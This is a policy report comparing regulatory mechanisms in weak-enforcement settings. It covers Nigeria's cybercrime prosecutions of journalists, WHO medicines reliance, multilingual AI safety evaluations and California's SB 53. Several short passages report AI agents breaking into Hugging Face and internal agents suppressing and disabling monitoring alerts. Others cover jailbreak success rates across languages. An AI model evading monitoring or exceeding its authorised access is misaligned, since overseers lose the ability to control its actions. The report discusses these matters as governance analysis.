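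Police can bring such a charge against a journalist without seizing a server or waiting for records from abroad. The article is online, the author's name is usually on it, and the complainant can say how it made them feel.

A Nigerian rights group challenged the section at the regional court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). In *Incorporated Trustees of Laws and Rights Awareness Initiatives v. Nigeria* (2020), the judges admitted that people could interpret "grossly offensive" differently, but found the section clear enough to count as law. They also accepted that protecting other people's rights was a legitimate aim. They ruled against Nigeria because such heavy fines and prison terms were disproportionate and unnecessary in a democratic society, and ordered it to repeal or amend the section.

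The group listed nine arrests as evidence that Nigeria had misused the law, but it offered no testimony from the people concerned and relied largely on an opinion article from a news website. The court therefore dismissed that part of the claim. MFWA's *ECOWAS court orders Nigeria to align its cybercrime law* describes a second case, in which the same court ruled against Section 24 again in March 2022.

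Nigeria amended the Act in February 2024 through the National Assembly's *Cybercrimes (Prohibition, Prevention, etc) (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2024). The official purpose was to insert words "inadvertently omitted" from the original, but the amendment also narrowed the first subsection of Section 24. *3 Nigerian journalists detained on cybercrime allegations despite reform* (2025), by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press freedom organisation in New York, explains the change. The subsection now covers pornographic messages, and messages the sender knows to be false and sends to cause a breakdown of law and order or threaten life. The maximum prison term is still three years.

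This was an improvement, since annoying an official is no longer enough. But the amendment did not change subsection 24(2)(a), which carries a ten-year sentence. The Act also still defines cyberstalking as conduct towards a specific person that would make a reasonable person "feel fear", according to allAfrica's *End Use of Cybercrime Act Against Journalists, Activists*.

### Prosecutions since the amendment

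In September 2024, seven months after the reform, prosecutors charged four journalists under Section 24 over reports that accused a bank's chief executive of fraud (CPJ saw the charge sheet). In July 2026, a judge in Abuja sent Stanley Ugagbe of the news site Secret Reporters to prison for two months to await trial. CPJ's *Nigeria jails journalist for 2 months pending trial over corruption reporting* (2026) reports that he and his publisher face six charges, for cybercrime and defamation, after they reported on the property and conduct of a deputy governor of the central bank.

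The most recent case concerns the Foundation for Investigative Journalism, a Nigerian news organisation. In late 2023 and early 2024 it published articles about suspected irregularities in the office of a presidential aide, Adejoke Orelope-Adefulire. allAfrica's *Nigeria Remands FIJ Founder Fisayo Soyombo As Reporter Daniel Ojukwu Remains Detained* (2026), a statement from CPJ, reports that prosecutors first brought 12 counts and then cut them to five, all for cyberstalking under subsection 24(2)(a). The prosecution therefore has to argue that the articles were meant to harass the aide and put her in fear of death or violence. The count that names Soyombo, the organisation's founder, concerns a review of the year's corruption scandals by another journalist.

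Ojukwu has been in prison since 10 November. He collapsed in court on 1 December, when the judge said she did not "do bail" before hearing witnesses, and sent Soyombo to prison too. Both men have pleaded not guilty, and the court will hear the first witnesses on 8 December. A prosecution lawyer told CPJ that the law allows such cases and that the journalists could sue for damages if the court acquits them.

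CPJ counts at least 25 journalists prosecuted under the Act before the amendment and at least 15 detained or charged since. The later figure may include people who were never charged, so comparing the two doesn't show whether prosecutions have become more frequent. Both figures also leave out activists and ordinary social media users. Nigeria doesn't appear to publish charges under the Act by offence. Without such a count, nobody can say what share of its cybercrime cases concern speech, or whether police bring speech cases instead of pursuing hackers.

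### Weak skill or political motive?

One explanation for these prosecutions is that police who can't prove an intrusion bring whatever charges the law makes easy. Another is that powerful people want to silence critics and would do so however skilled the police were. The two explanations predict different targets and different results in court.

Police often lose cybercrime cases against journalists, which suggests that weak skill isn't the main reason they bring them. If it were, they should choose cases they can win. *The powerful Nigerians using Cybercrimes Act to hound journalists*, a 2026 article from Nigeria's International Centre for Investigative Reporting, follows several cases against reporters. Every case for which it gives a final result ended in dismissal or acquittal. In one, police arrested two journalists in February 2024 after they reported on shoddy building work at a polytechnic,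 and charged them the next day. Almost 11 months later, a magistrate struck out the charges because they were an abuse of process and the prosecution hadn't pursued them diligently. The prosecution had never produced evidence that the reports were false.

Speech offences are therefore easier to charge than to prove. In the deterrence formula, a company pays nothing until the state has proved its case and collected the fine, but a journalist can spend months in a cell before any trial. Agba Jalingo, who reported on alleged corruption involving a state governor, spent nearly six months in detention after his arrest in August 2019, and a court acquitted him only in 2022. If the purpose is to frighten reporters, the arrest may be enough without a conviction.

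The complainants' identities also point to motive. The ICIR traces cases to ten people, including three members of the House of Representatives, a presidential aide, a deputy governor of the central bank and the head of a property company. But it set out to write about powerful complainants, so its list can't show how often ordinary Nigerians use the law against each other. The ICIR also has a stake in the dispute. In 2024, police questioned Nurudeen Akewushola, who wrote the article, and his director for more than nine hours over a complaint from the property company's owner, who is suing the ICIR.

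The EFCC's record is further evidence that a shortage of skill alone doesn't explain why police arrest journalists. Nigerian investigators can find cybercriminals who will plead guilty, so police who only wanted easy convictions could pursue plenty of impersonators instead of arresting a reporter who writes about the president's staff.

Weak institutions still matter, but the problem lies more in the courts than in forensic laboratories. Ayode Longe of Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian campaign group, told the ICIR that a civil defamation suit can take five to 20 years. He said that rich people find it quicker and cheaper to pay the police, whom his group has called a "gun for hire". The police didn't answer the ICIR's requests for comment. Some complainants may have a genuine grievance, and faster civil courts would give them less reason to go to the police. But Longe's account suggests that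 complainants also prefer the police because a civil court might find that the journalist was right.

Political and private motives thus seem to explain most of who gets arrested, while a vague law and slow courts make the arrests easy. Forensic skill explains little of it, and improving that skill could do harm. The equipment that 78 percent of agencies told INTERPOL they lacked includes devices for tracking mobile phones, which police could use to find a journalist's source as well as a ransomware gang.

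New laws on AI could create the same temptation. In INTERPOL's 2026 survey, 31 percent of countries called for urgent legal reform, and AI-enabled fraud was among the subjects they raised. An offence such as using a cloned voice to obtain money gives police something definite to prove. A ban on "harmful" AI content would be closer to the old Section 24. Officials who know nothing about how a model works could still use such a ban to arrest someone who posted a satirical picture of a minister.

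### The UN convention as a route to help

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime is meant to make countries' laws more alike and help their police exchange evidence. It opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025 and needs 40 ratifications to take effect. African governments had a large part in it. Algeria chaired the committee that drafted the text, and 21 African countries had signed within a week.

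In a 2025 commentary, *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention*, the London think tank Chatham House welcomes this but doubts that the treaty will fit African conditions. Western countries made most of the submissions that defined the text, and the negotiators drew heavily on the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty. Chatham House argues that standards based on Western systems and capacity often don't reflect conditions in developing countries, especially African ones with limited digital infrastructure.

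Only 13 African countries have ratified the Budapest Convention, and INTERPOL found that even they don't consistently provide the round-the-clock assistance it requires. A unit of eight people can't easily keep someone on duty every night to answer urgent requests from Europe.

But Western assumptions are only part of the problem, because a treaty of African origin has done hardly better. The African Union (AU) adopted the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, and only 16 of its 55 members have ratified it. Algeria and Nigeria, which helped lead the UN negotiations, are not among them. Chatham House says ratification has been low because the convention covers cybersecurity, data protection and electronic commerce together, while most African countries legislate on cybersecurity and data protection separately.

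The case for joining the UN convention rests largely on what poorer countries could get from it. The convention provides for technical assistance and capacity building, and many African governments pushed for clearer obligations on both during the talks. A police force that needs account records from Dubai would also benefit if more countries accepted the same procedure for requesting them. This could shorten the cross-border delays that 89 percent of INTERPOL's respondents named as their biggest obstacle.

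Countries don't need the convention to receive help, however. Britain paid for Serengeti 2.0 and set up a joint cybercrime team with Nigeria before the treaty opened for signature. The convention could make such help less dependent on one donor, but only if rich countries provide money and staff. Chatham House wants the AU to write model laws and shared definitions and to coordinate training. It warns that outsiders may otherwise decide what the cooperation covers.

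The definitions will matter for journalists too. The convention mainly covers crimes that depend on computers, such as hacking, and commits its members not to suppress human rights. During the negotiations, Nigeria suggested adding broader offences from its own law, including cyberstalking. Chatham House therefore also asks the AU for regional guidance on applying cybercrime laws in line with human rights. Guidance may not achieve much in Nigeria, where prosecutors still use subsection 24(2)(a) against reporters even though the ECOWAS court has twice told the country to change Section 24.

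## Medicines: relying on another country's regulator

Foreign partners can lend African police their forensic skills, but each crime needs a new investigation. Cooperation can save medicines regulators more work, because a drug assessed in one country is the same drug in the next. Fully assessing a new drug takes chemists, doctors, statisticians and inspectors who can visit the factory. A country without these people can still make its own decision by using the work of a country that has them.

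The World Health Organization (WHO 2021) defines reliance as giving "significant weight" to another authority's assessment while remaining accountable for the decision. An authority can also accept another's decision outright, which WHO calls recognition. This usually requires a binding legal agreement. Rich countries rely on each other's regulators too. The EU, for example, introduced mutual recognition of medicine approvals between its members in 1995.

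At a minimum, the relying authority checks that the product is the same one the other authority assessed. It may also check that the findings apply locally, since a medicine that keeps well in a cool climate can spoil in a hot one, and local patients may have other diseases or take other drugs. With more staff, it can review part of the data itself or share the assessment with other countries.

### Rating the regulators

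WHO rates national regulators from level 1 to level 4. The rating tool has about 300 indicators on subjects such as clinical trials, laboratory testing and market surveillance, according to the Gates Foundation, which supported its development. A regulator at level 1 has only some elements of a working system, and one at level 2 performs some of the essential functions. A regulator at level 3 has a stable system that works well, and one at level 4 also keeps improving. WHO has estimated that about seven in ten national regulators are still at level 1 or 2. WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026) lists nine African countries that had reached level 3 by the end of 2025, most recently Ethiopia.

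WHO also publishes a list of authorities that others can rely on. An authority must pass both the benchmarking and a performance evaluation to join it (WHO, 2025). The list is replacing an older category, the "stringent regulatory authority", which depended largely on whether a country belonged to a particular international council, or had ties to it, before October 2015. By the end of 2025 the new list had 41 authorities in 38 countries, including Indonesia. The entries are specific. Austria's, for example, lists the types of medicine and the functions, such as factory inspection, that it covers (WHO, 2025). A similar list for AI evaluators could include an institute for its tests of hacking ability but not for its tests of biological risk.

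### Twelve working days in Zambia

Zambia's medicines regulator approved lenacapavir, a drug that prevents HIV infection, on 4 November 2025 after 12 working days of review. Zimbabwe's regulator took 18. Zimbabwe is one of the nine African countries at level 3 and Zambia isn't, so a regulator doesn't need a high rating to use somebody else's assessment quickly.

Both used WHO's collaborative registration procedure, which has two versions. One draws on WHO's own assessments under its prequalification programme, which mainly serves UN agencies and other large buyers. The other, used for lenacapavir, draws on the work of a trusted national or regional regulator. WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for medicines and vaccines approved by Stringent Regulatory Authorities* describes the second version.

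A trusted authority outside Zambia first assesses the manufacturer's evidence and approves the drug. The manufacturer then applies in Zambia with essentially the same file. It must confirm that the product has the same ingredients, strength, manufacturing process and suppliers of the active ingredient. It must also agree to let Zambian officials see the trusted authority's reports, since WHO (2018) leaves that choice to the manufacturer.

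Officials in Zambia check that the product is the same, consider the climate, the patients and the local label, and then decide without repeating the clinical analysis. When WHO did the assessment itself, its *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines* says named officials read the reports on a secure platform under a confidentiality agreement. The authority promises to decide within 90 days of getting access and has 30 more days to communicate the decision. After approval, local officials still have to watch for side effects, fakes and changes to the product.

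Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO prequalification* gives a median time to registration of 90 days under the procedure, compared with about two years on the ordinary route. For diagnostic tests, WHO reports an average of 71 days across 38 registrations. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of reliance somewhat, because these products had already passed a demanding assessment and might have been registered faster than average anyway. But that alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 21 months.

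By the end of 2025, countries had used the procedure for 1,712 registrations. It still reaches only part of the market. Rethink Priorities estimates that prequalification covers about 10 percent of the products on WHO's list of essential medicines. Relying on a shared assessor also exposes countries to that assessor's problems. WHO's regulation department lost 35 experienced staff in 2025 after donors cut their funding.

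### Four syrups in The Gambia

Reliance speeds up a decision about a product, but officials also need to know whether each shipment matches what the trusted authority assessed. In the summer of 2022, doctors in The Gambia noticed that young children were dying of kidney failure. On 5 October, WHO issued an alert about four cough and cold syrups made by Maiden Pharmaceuticals of Haryana, India. Laboratories abroad had found that the syrups contained diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, poisonous industrial solvents that can get into a syrup through a contaminated ingredient. WHO linked the syrups to 66 deaths, and Gambian authorities later counted at least 70.

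| Check | Who should have made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Test ingredients for the toxic solvents | Maiden | State inspectors later reported that it hadn't tested its propylene glycol for them |
| Supervise the factory | Indian regulators | They had licensed Maiden to make the syrups for export |
| Register the syrups before import | The Gambia's Medicines Control Agency | It hadn't registered them |
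| Test the shipment on arrival | The Gambia, according to India's health ministry | The country had no laboratory able to do it |

India's government disputed the cause, saying in December 2022 that samples it had tested from the same batches were clean. But Gambian and American investigators concluded in 2023 that contaminated imported medicines had very probably caused the outbreak.

The Gambia hadn't yet joined WHO's procedure, and no trusted authority is known to have assessed the syrups, so the case isn't evidence against formal reliance. The Gambia was relying on India informally, without seeing any reports, while India's health ministry assumed that importing countries tested what they bought. Formal reliance would have kept out unregistered syrups if customs officers had enforced it, but it would not have caught a bad batch of a registered syrup. A contaminated drum of solvent could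 have reached Maiden's factory a year after even the best regulator had approved its recipe.

Detecting the solvents requires a laboratory, but the test is routine and far easier than evaluating a new drug. Both governments responded by having the testing done in India, where the laboratories are. Since June 2023, India has required exporters to have cough syrups tested in an approved laboratory before shipping them. In July 2023, The Gambia began requiring tests on all Indian medicines before they left India, and its government dismissed the two heads of the medicines agency. WHO has since trained regulators to detect the two solvents, and The Gambia joined the collaborative procedure in 2025.

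India's rule applied only to exports. In September and early October 2025, about 20 Indian children died after taking a contaminated syrup that another company had made for sale in India.

### Checking that the model is the same

A state that relied on another's evaluation of an AI model would face a problem similar to the Gambian one, because the service its citizens use may differ from the model the evaluators tested. Medicines regulators compare ingredients and suppliers, whereas an AI regulator would have to compare the model's version, its safeguards, the tools it can use and the standing instructions a company gives it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to report the version and settings they tested, the test's purpose and limits, and any conflict of interest.

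It also calls for margins of error, which an official with little training could easily overlook. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, its true rate on similar questions could plausibly be from 74 to 89 percent, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

The relying state could run something like a batch test by sending the local service a few hundred of the foreign evaluators' questions and checking whether the answers differ from the evaluators' results by more than chance would explain. This would take programmers and a statistician, but no frontier technical skill. The evaluators would have to share the questions confidentially, because a developer that knew them could train its model to answer them well. If the model is open-weight, an official can check that the files are identical to those the evaluators tested, although a local company may have removed the safeguards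 from its own copy.

Frequent updates are harder to handle. A drug's recipe can stay the same for decades, and the manufacturer has to report changes to it. A developer may change its model several times a year, so a relying state would need notice of each update and a rule for deciding which ones require a new evaluation. Otherwise, it could rely on a careful report about a model that is no longer in use.

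### Kiswahili, Telugu and other languages

Medicines regulators ask whether a drug will work in their climate. The equivalent question for AI is whether a model's safeguards hold in the languages people speak and for the jobs they give it. For *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), public institutes from nine jurisdictions tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about subjects such as crime and privacy, and people who knew each language judged the answers.

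On average, 85 percent of one model's answers and 74 percent of the other's were acceptable. Most languages scored slightly below English. The gap was wider for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. In Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of these. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points. On privacy, however, English did worse than other languages. The institutes ran most tests once and had few people to judge the answers, so the small differences mean little. But a Kenyan regulator couldn't take a good result in English as proof of safety in Kiswahili.

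The institutes also tried using another AI model as the judge, which would save a poor state a lot of work. Its judgments differed from those of the human judges on 19 percent of answers in Japanese and 15 percent in Telugu. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. Local speakers are therefore still necessary, and Kenya has far more of this expertise than London does.

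A later exercise tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages, involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks. Of the two models tested, one passed between 33 and 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the other between 14 and 35 percent. The institutes also failed an agent for refusing or bungling a harmless task, so a low pass rate doesn't necessarily mean that the agent was unsafe. The languages showed no consistent pattern, so an official couldn't estimate the result in another language by subtracting a fixed amount from the English one.

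A state couldn't use either report to decide anything about a particular product. Seah and colleagues don't name the models they tested, and Vij and colleagues name their two models but don't reveal which scores belong to which. A medicines regulator likewise couldn't use a report that identified a drug only as "Drug A". The institutes wanted to improve their methods, and anonymity probably made it easier to cooperate.

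### A network of ten

The institutes behind these exercises belong to an international network founded in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and China is not a member. The United States did not take part in either exercise.

The UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published in December 2025, that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The members had by then agreed that evaluators should state what a test is for, make it repeatable and write their main findings so that non-specialists can follow them. They had not agreed on what information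 to share, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on best practice. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance covers choosing suitable tests, making results comparable and getting a model's best performance. The members planned to work on agents next. By late 2026 they had common methods and had run at least three joint exercises, the first in late 2024, but they apparently had no procedure for one member to base a decision on another's evaluation. WHO's medicines system began with a certification scheme in 1969 and took decades to develop such a procedure.

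Canada's guidance proposes that evaluators tell the public enough to understand the results, give trusted governments more, and tell the developer about every weakness. Public reports would omit ways of breaking a model's safeguards, because attackers could use them as instructions. The guidance counts members of the network as trusted, but most poor countries aren't members. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that even within the network, Britain and the United States should share some kinds of information, withhold others and decide the rest case by case. Zambia can read a confidential report on lenacapavir because it signed an agreement and the manufacturer consented. No comparable arrangement seems to exist for a country outside the network that wants to read a report on a frontier model.

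The assessor also has to be willing and able to publish its findings. CAISI reportedly wasn't free to do so during the dispute over Fable 5, when other governments had most reason to want them. The EU's AI Office could become a better source, because it can demand access to models that developers would rather not submit. It would still have to protect trade secrets, and an evaluation it made for a court case might stay confidential for years.

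### Who decides?

Critics object that a state that relies on foreign assessments gives up part of its sovereignty. The worry has some basis in trade politics. Lang's *Regulatory “Reliance” in Global Trade Governance* describes reliance arrangements as increasingly common in trade alliances. A poor country could have to accept a richer partner's approvals to gain access to that partner's market.

WHO replies that the relying authority chooses whom to rely on, and when, and can still refuse the product. IFPMA's *Best practices for unilateral reliance for initial marketing authorization* (2025) goes further, arguing that reliance strengthens a regulator's decisions. IFPMA represents drug manufacturers, which gain from faster approvals, but the argument is sound where the alternative is a two-year queue or a decision by officials who can't assess the evidence. It is weaker where the regulator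 has no staff who could find a reason to disagree. The legal right to refuse is then of little use, so WHO insists that reliance doesn't replace a capable local authority.

The objection has more force for AI, because evaluations involve national interests and values. In February 2026 NIST said that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, and the companies it tests include some of America's most valuable. Countries also disagree about what counts as harm. One prompt in the multilingual exercise tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that the request was legal in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016.

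A state can deal with such differences by relying on another country's measurements but making its own judgement. For instance, it could accept Britain's finding on how often a model helps with a cyberattack and still set a stricter limit. It would need the underlying results to do this, because accepting a statement that a model has passed also means accepting the other country's threshold. It could also name several evaluators it trusts, as WHO advises medicines regulators to do, so that no single government can mislead it or cut it off. It would have few to choose from at first, because few institutes can test a frontier model before release, and most of those depend on the developer for access.

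## Which safety mechanisms still work when enforcement is weak

A foreign evaluation can show officials what a model does, but they still need a rule that makes the developer act on the findings. Four questions help identify rules that an understaffed agency can enforce: what must officials understand, who notices a breach, who can make the firm comply, and what happens if nobody checks?

American officials used an improvised form of licensing to take Fable 5 offline within a day, but they had no published standard for when to do so. Britain's AI Security Institute can find a model's faults through state evaluation, but it can't order the developer to fix them. In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly once the plants they audited stopped choosing and paying them. Reliance on a foreign regulator's assessment got an HIV drug approved in Zambia in 12 working days, but this approach protects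 nobody if the product on sale differs from the one assessed. The table compares these four mechanisms with seven others.

| Mechanism | What officials must understand | Who notices a breach | Who can make the firm comply | If nobody checks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | What the model can do and how much danger to accept | Officials, ideally before release | An authority that can block the product | Approvals mean nothing, or depend on favours | Weak: one improvised American episode |
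| State evaluation | How to test a frontier model | The state's testers | Usually another public body | Dangers stay hidden | Moderate that it finds faults, weak that it changes conduct |
| Audits | How to choose, pay and check auditors | Auditors | Officials who act on the report | False assurance | Strong for pollution, weak for AI |
| Reliance | Whether the product is the same and suits local conditions | The foreign assessor, then local officials | The local authority | An untested product gets in | Good for medicines, none for AI |
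| Safety plans and incident reports | What a report must contain and, for more benefit, whether it is true | Mainly the company and its staff | Prosecutors and courts | Some companies still publish, others leave things out | Weak: one law, in its first year |
| Compute thresholds | Arithmetic, and how companies use their chips | The company or its suppliers | Whoever enforces the duties above the threshold | Companies decide whether the law covers them | Weak |
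| Flat bans | Little if anyone can see the banned thing, a great deal if only tests reveal it | The public or expert testers | Police, courts and gatekeepers | Firms ignore the ban, or officials use it selectively | Moderate for visible conduct, none for traits of models |
| Lawsuits and insurance | How to judge evidence of harm | Victims and insurers | Courts, if the firm has assets within reach | Victims can still sue, but only after the harm | Good theory, some privacy cases, no AI catastrophe |
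| Whistleblower protection | What an insider's documents mean | Employees | An authority that can investigate | Workers may trust protection they don't have | Weak for AI |
| Cloud and chip controls | Who is buying computing power, and how much | Suppliers | Suppliers and their home government | Suppliers sell to anyone | Moderate for app stores, weak for AI training |
| Funders' conditions | What the contract promised | The funder and local people | The funder, by stopping payment | Paperwork without safety | Weak: a few small projects |

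### Safety plans under California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover ten subjects, including how the company tests for dangerous abilities, uses outside assessors and protects its models from theft. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets.

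The law requires each company to write its own safety plan but doesn't set a minimum level of safety. A company breaks the law if it doesn't follow its plan or makes a materially false statement about it. Officials therefore don't have to write a technical standard, a task that delayed New York City's law on hiring tools. But a company that promises little can easily comply. A clerk can check that a plan exists and covers the ten subjects. To prove that a company ignored its plan, the state needs internal documents and someone who understands them.

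*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that under the law, the state trusts companies to design their own precautions because they hold much of the technical expertise, and public bodies then verify what the companies claim. The report adds that California still has to strengthen its system for evaluating models, so the verification is unfinished. The people who could do it are also in demand elsewhere. One of the report's contributors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, but another has gone to Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI.

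Only California's attorney general can sue under the law's penalty clause, for at most $1 million per violation. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005 percent of revenue, the same share as Kenya's maximum fine for the largest firm in the earlier comparison. Fines for several violations would add up, but a company of that size probably worries more about its reputation.

### The hack that California's law missed

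A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Under the law, loss of control over a model counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which is narrower than the "injuries or damages" Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

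When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California said the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Better engineers at the Office of Emergency Services would not have helped, because the law's definition of an incident didn't require the company to report. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a wider definition that includes events that could have caused harm, though this would give officials more reports to sort.

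European law worked better in this case. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the AI Act required OpenAI to report the hack, though some lawyers think the Act exempts such testing. OpenAI told the AI Office about the hack, but Bastians and Herbosch warn that the Act may not cover future incidents.

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security. This requirement would close the gap the hack exposed, but it could also burden competitors, since OpenAI has already paid for such monitoring. Darren Kimura, a chief executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that smaller companies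 may find the cost harder to absorb.

California meanwhile used older laws. In August, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding answers about the hack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, 2 October). Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses the company of deception and of being a public nuisance, an old legal concept for conduct that endangers the community (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices at issue.

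According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (quoted in Johnson (2026), *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with Bonta's office, and no court has yet ruled on the dispute. If the complaint is roughly accurate, a rich state with full legal powers over a local company learned little that wasn't already public, and a regulator in Abuja or Nairobi could expect to learn less.

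In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and Bonta's complaint cites this. Such disclosures can give other enforcers evidence that they couldn't have found themselves. But a company that sees its disclosures quoted in a lawsuit may publish less next time, especially where the law doesn't require it to publish anything.

### New York's version, and readers abroad

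New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, gives the act's starting date as 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident and will face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will assess large developers and write detailed rules. The department already has lawyers and examiners because it has long supervised banks and insurers, but it will need people who understand models.

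Illinois has passed a similar law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the White House is urging Congress to override state AI laws, which could end all three even if they work well.

Countries that could never enforce California's SB 53 can still benefit from it. An official in Nairobi can read a safety plan that a company published to comply with the law and ask whether the precautions also apply in Kenya. Publication is therefore a good example of graceful degradation, because it keeps some of its value where enforcement is weak.

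Incident reports are less useful abroad, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary from 2027, but it will be anonymized, so the public won't learn which models were involved (Johnson, CalMatters, 2025). The office may pass individual reports to the federal government and state agencies. The law doesn't mention foreign governments, so a country that wants to learn about incidents has to require its own reports or negotiate an exchange of information.

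### A threshold in computing power

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the basic calculations that a chip performs. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower, presuming that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that such thresholds appeal to lawmakers because, for several years, companies made models more capable mainly by using more computing power in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. This took scarce chips and a lot of energy, so a regulator could identify the leading companies by watching who bought them, and leave smaller companies alone.

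The rule takes one line to write, and the calculation looks easy too:

Training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose a company trains a model on 30,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second. If the company uses 40 percent of that capacity, the total is 1.04 × 10^26 operations and SB 53 applies, but at 35 percent the total is 0.91 × 10^26 and it doesn't. An inspector can count the chips and estimate their speed, but has to rely on the company's records for how much of their capacity it used and which model it trained on them.

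Koonin (2026) argues in *Regulating AI Development* that AI has nothing like the enrichment plants that nuclear inspectors can visit, because a data centre training a language model looks like one forecasting the weather. But his example, a model with 70 billion parameters on a rented cluster, is far from the frontier. A frontier training run needs so many chips and so much electricity that suppliers know where the site is. They may not know what is being trained there, but a regulator could at least work out which company to ask.

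Small errors in the calculation don't matter for a model ten times over the threshold, so the threshold is fairly reliable for the largest developers, but it is easy to dispute for models near the line. California's lawmakers seem to have expected problems with the definitions, because they require the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update them, with the aim of making them verifiable by someone other than the developer.

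The threshold also goes out of date. Companies increasingly improve their models by having them compute more when answering a question, which Caputo calls inference-time reasoning. SB 53 counts computing power used in later stages of training, such as fine-tuning, but not the computing power a model uses to answer. A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one and get much of the ability with far less computation. Researchers disagreed about whether pretraining was running out of data when Caputo wrote in early 2025, but his objection holds either way because a dangerous ability can come from a source that the threshold doesn't measure.

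The EU lets the Commission designate models even if they fall below its threshold, but someone then has to judge what those models can do. A threshold stays useful only if specialists keep revising it. A state without specialists could adopt the threshold California or the EU is using, much as poorer countries adopt foreign drug assessments. It could then check whether a developer has declared itself covered there.

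### Bans on conduct and bans on traits

Regulators need little technical skill to enforce a ban when anyone can see the banned thing. Kenya's suspension of Worldcoin's eye scans was easy to enforce for this reason. A rule against AI cameras in classrooms would also be easy to enforce, and parents would probably report breaches. Some schools would obey such a rule even if nobody enforced it.

A ban on what a model could become is much harder to enforce. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems that show any of a list of "precursor" traits. It would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the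 libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the bill would cover models people already use.

Governments would ban precursors because they may be unable to stop a superintelligent system once it exists. But officials can't observe a precursor trait directly, so somebody has to test for it, and a developer that would lose its model if the trait were found has a strong incentive to make the test easy to pass. The testers would need at least as much skill as a licensing authority's staff, and they couldn't approve a model with conditions, as a licensing authority could. The bill's sponsors propose a new department, which suggests that they expect the government to need considerable expertise.

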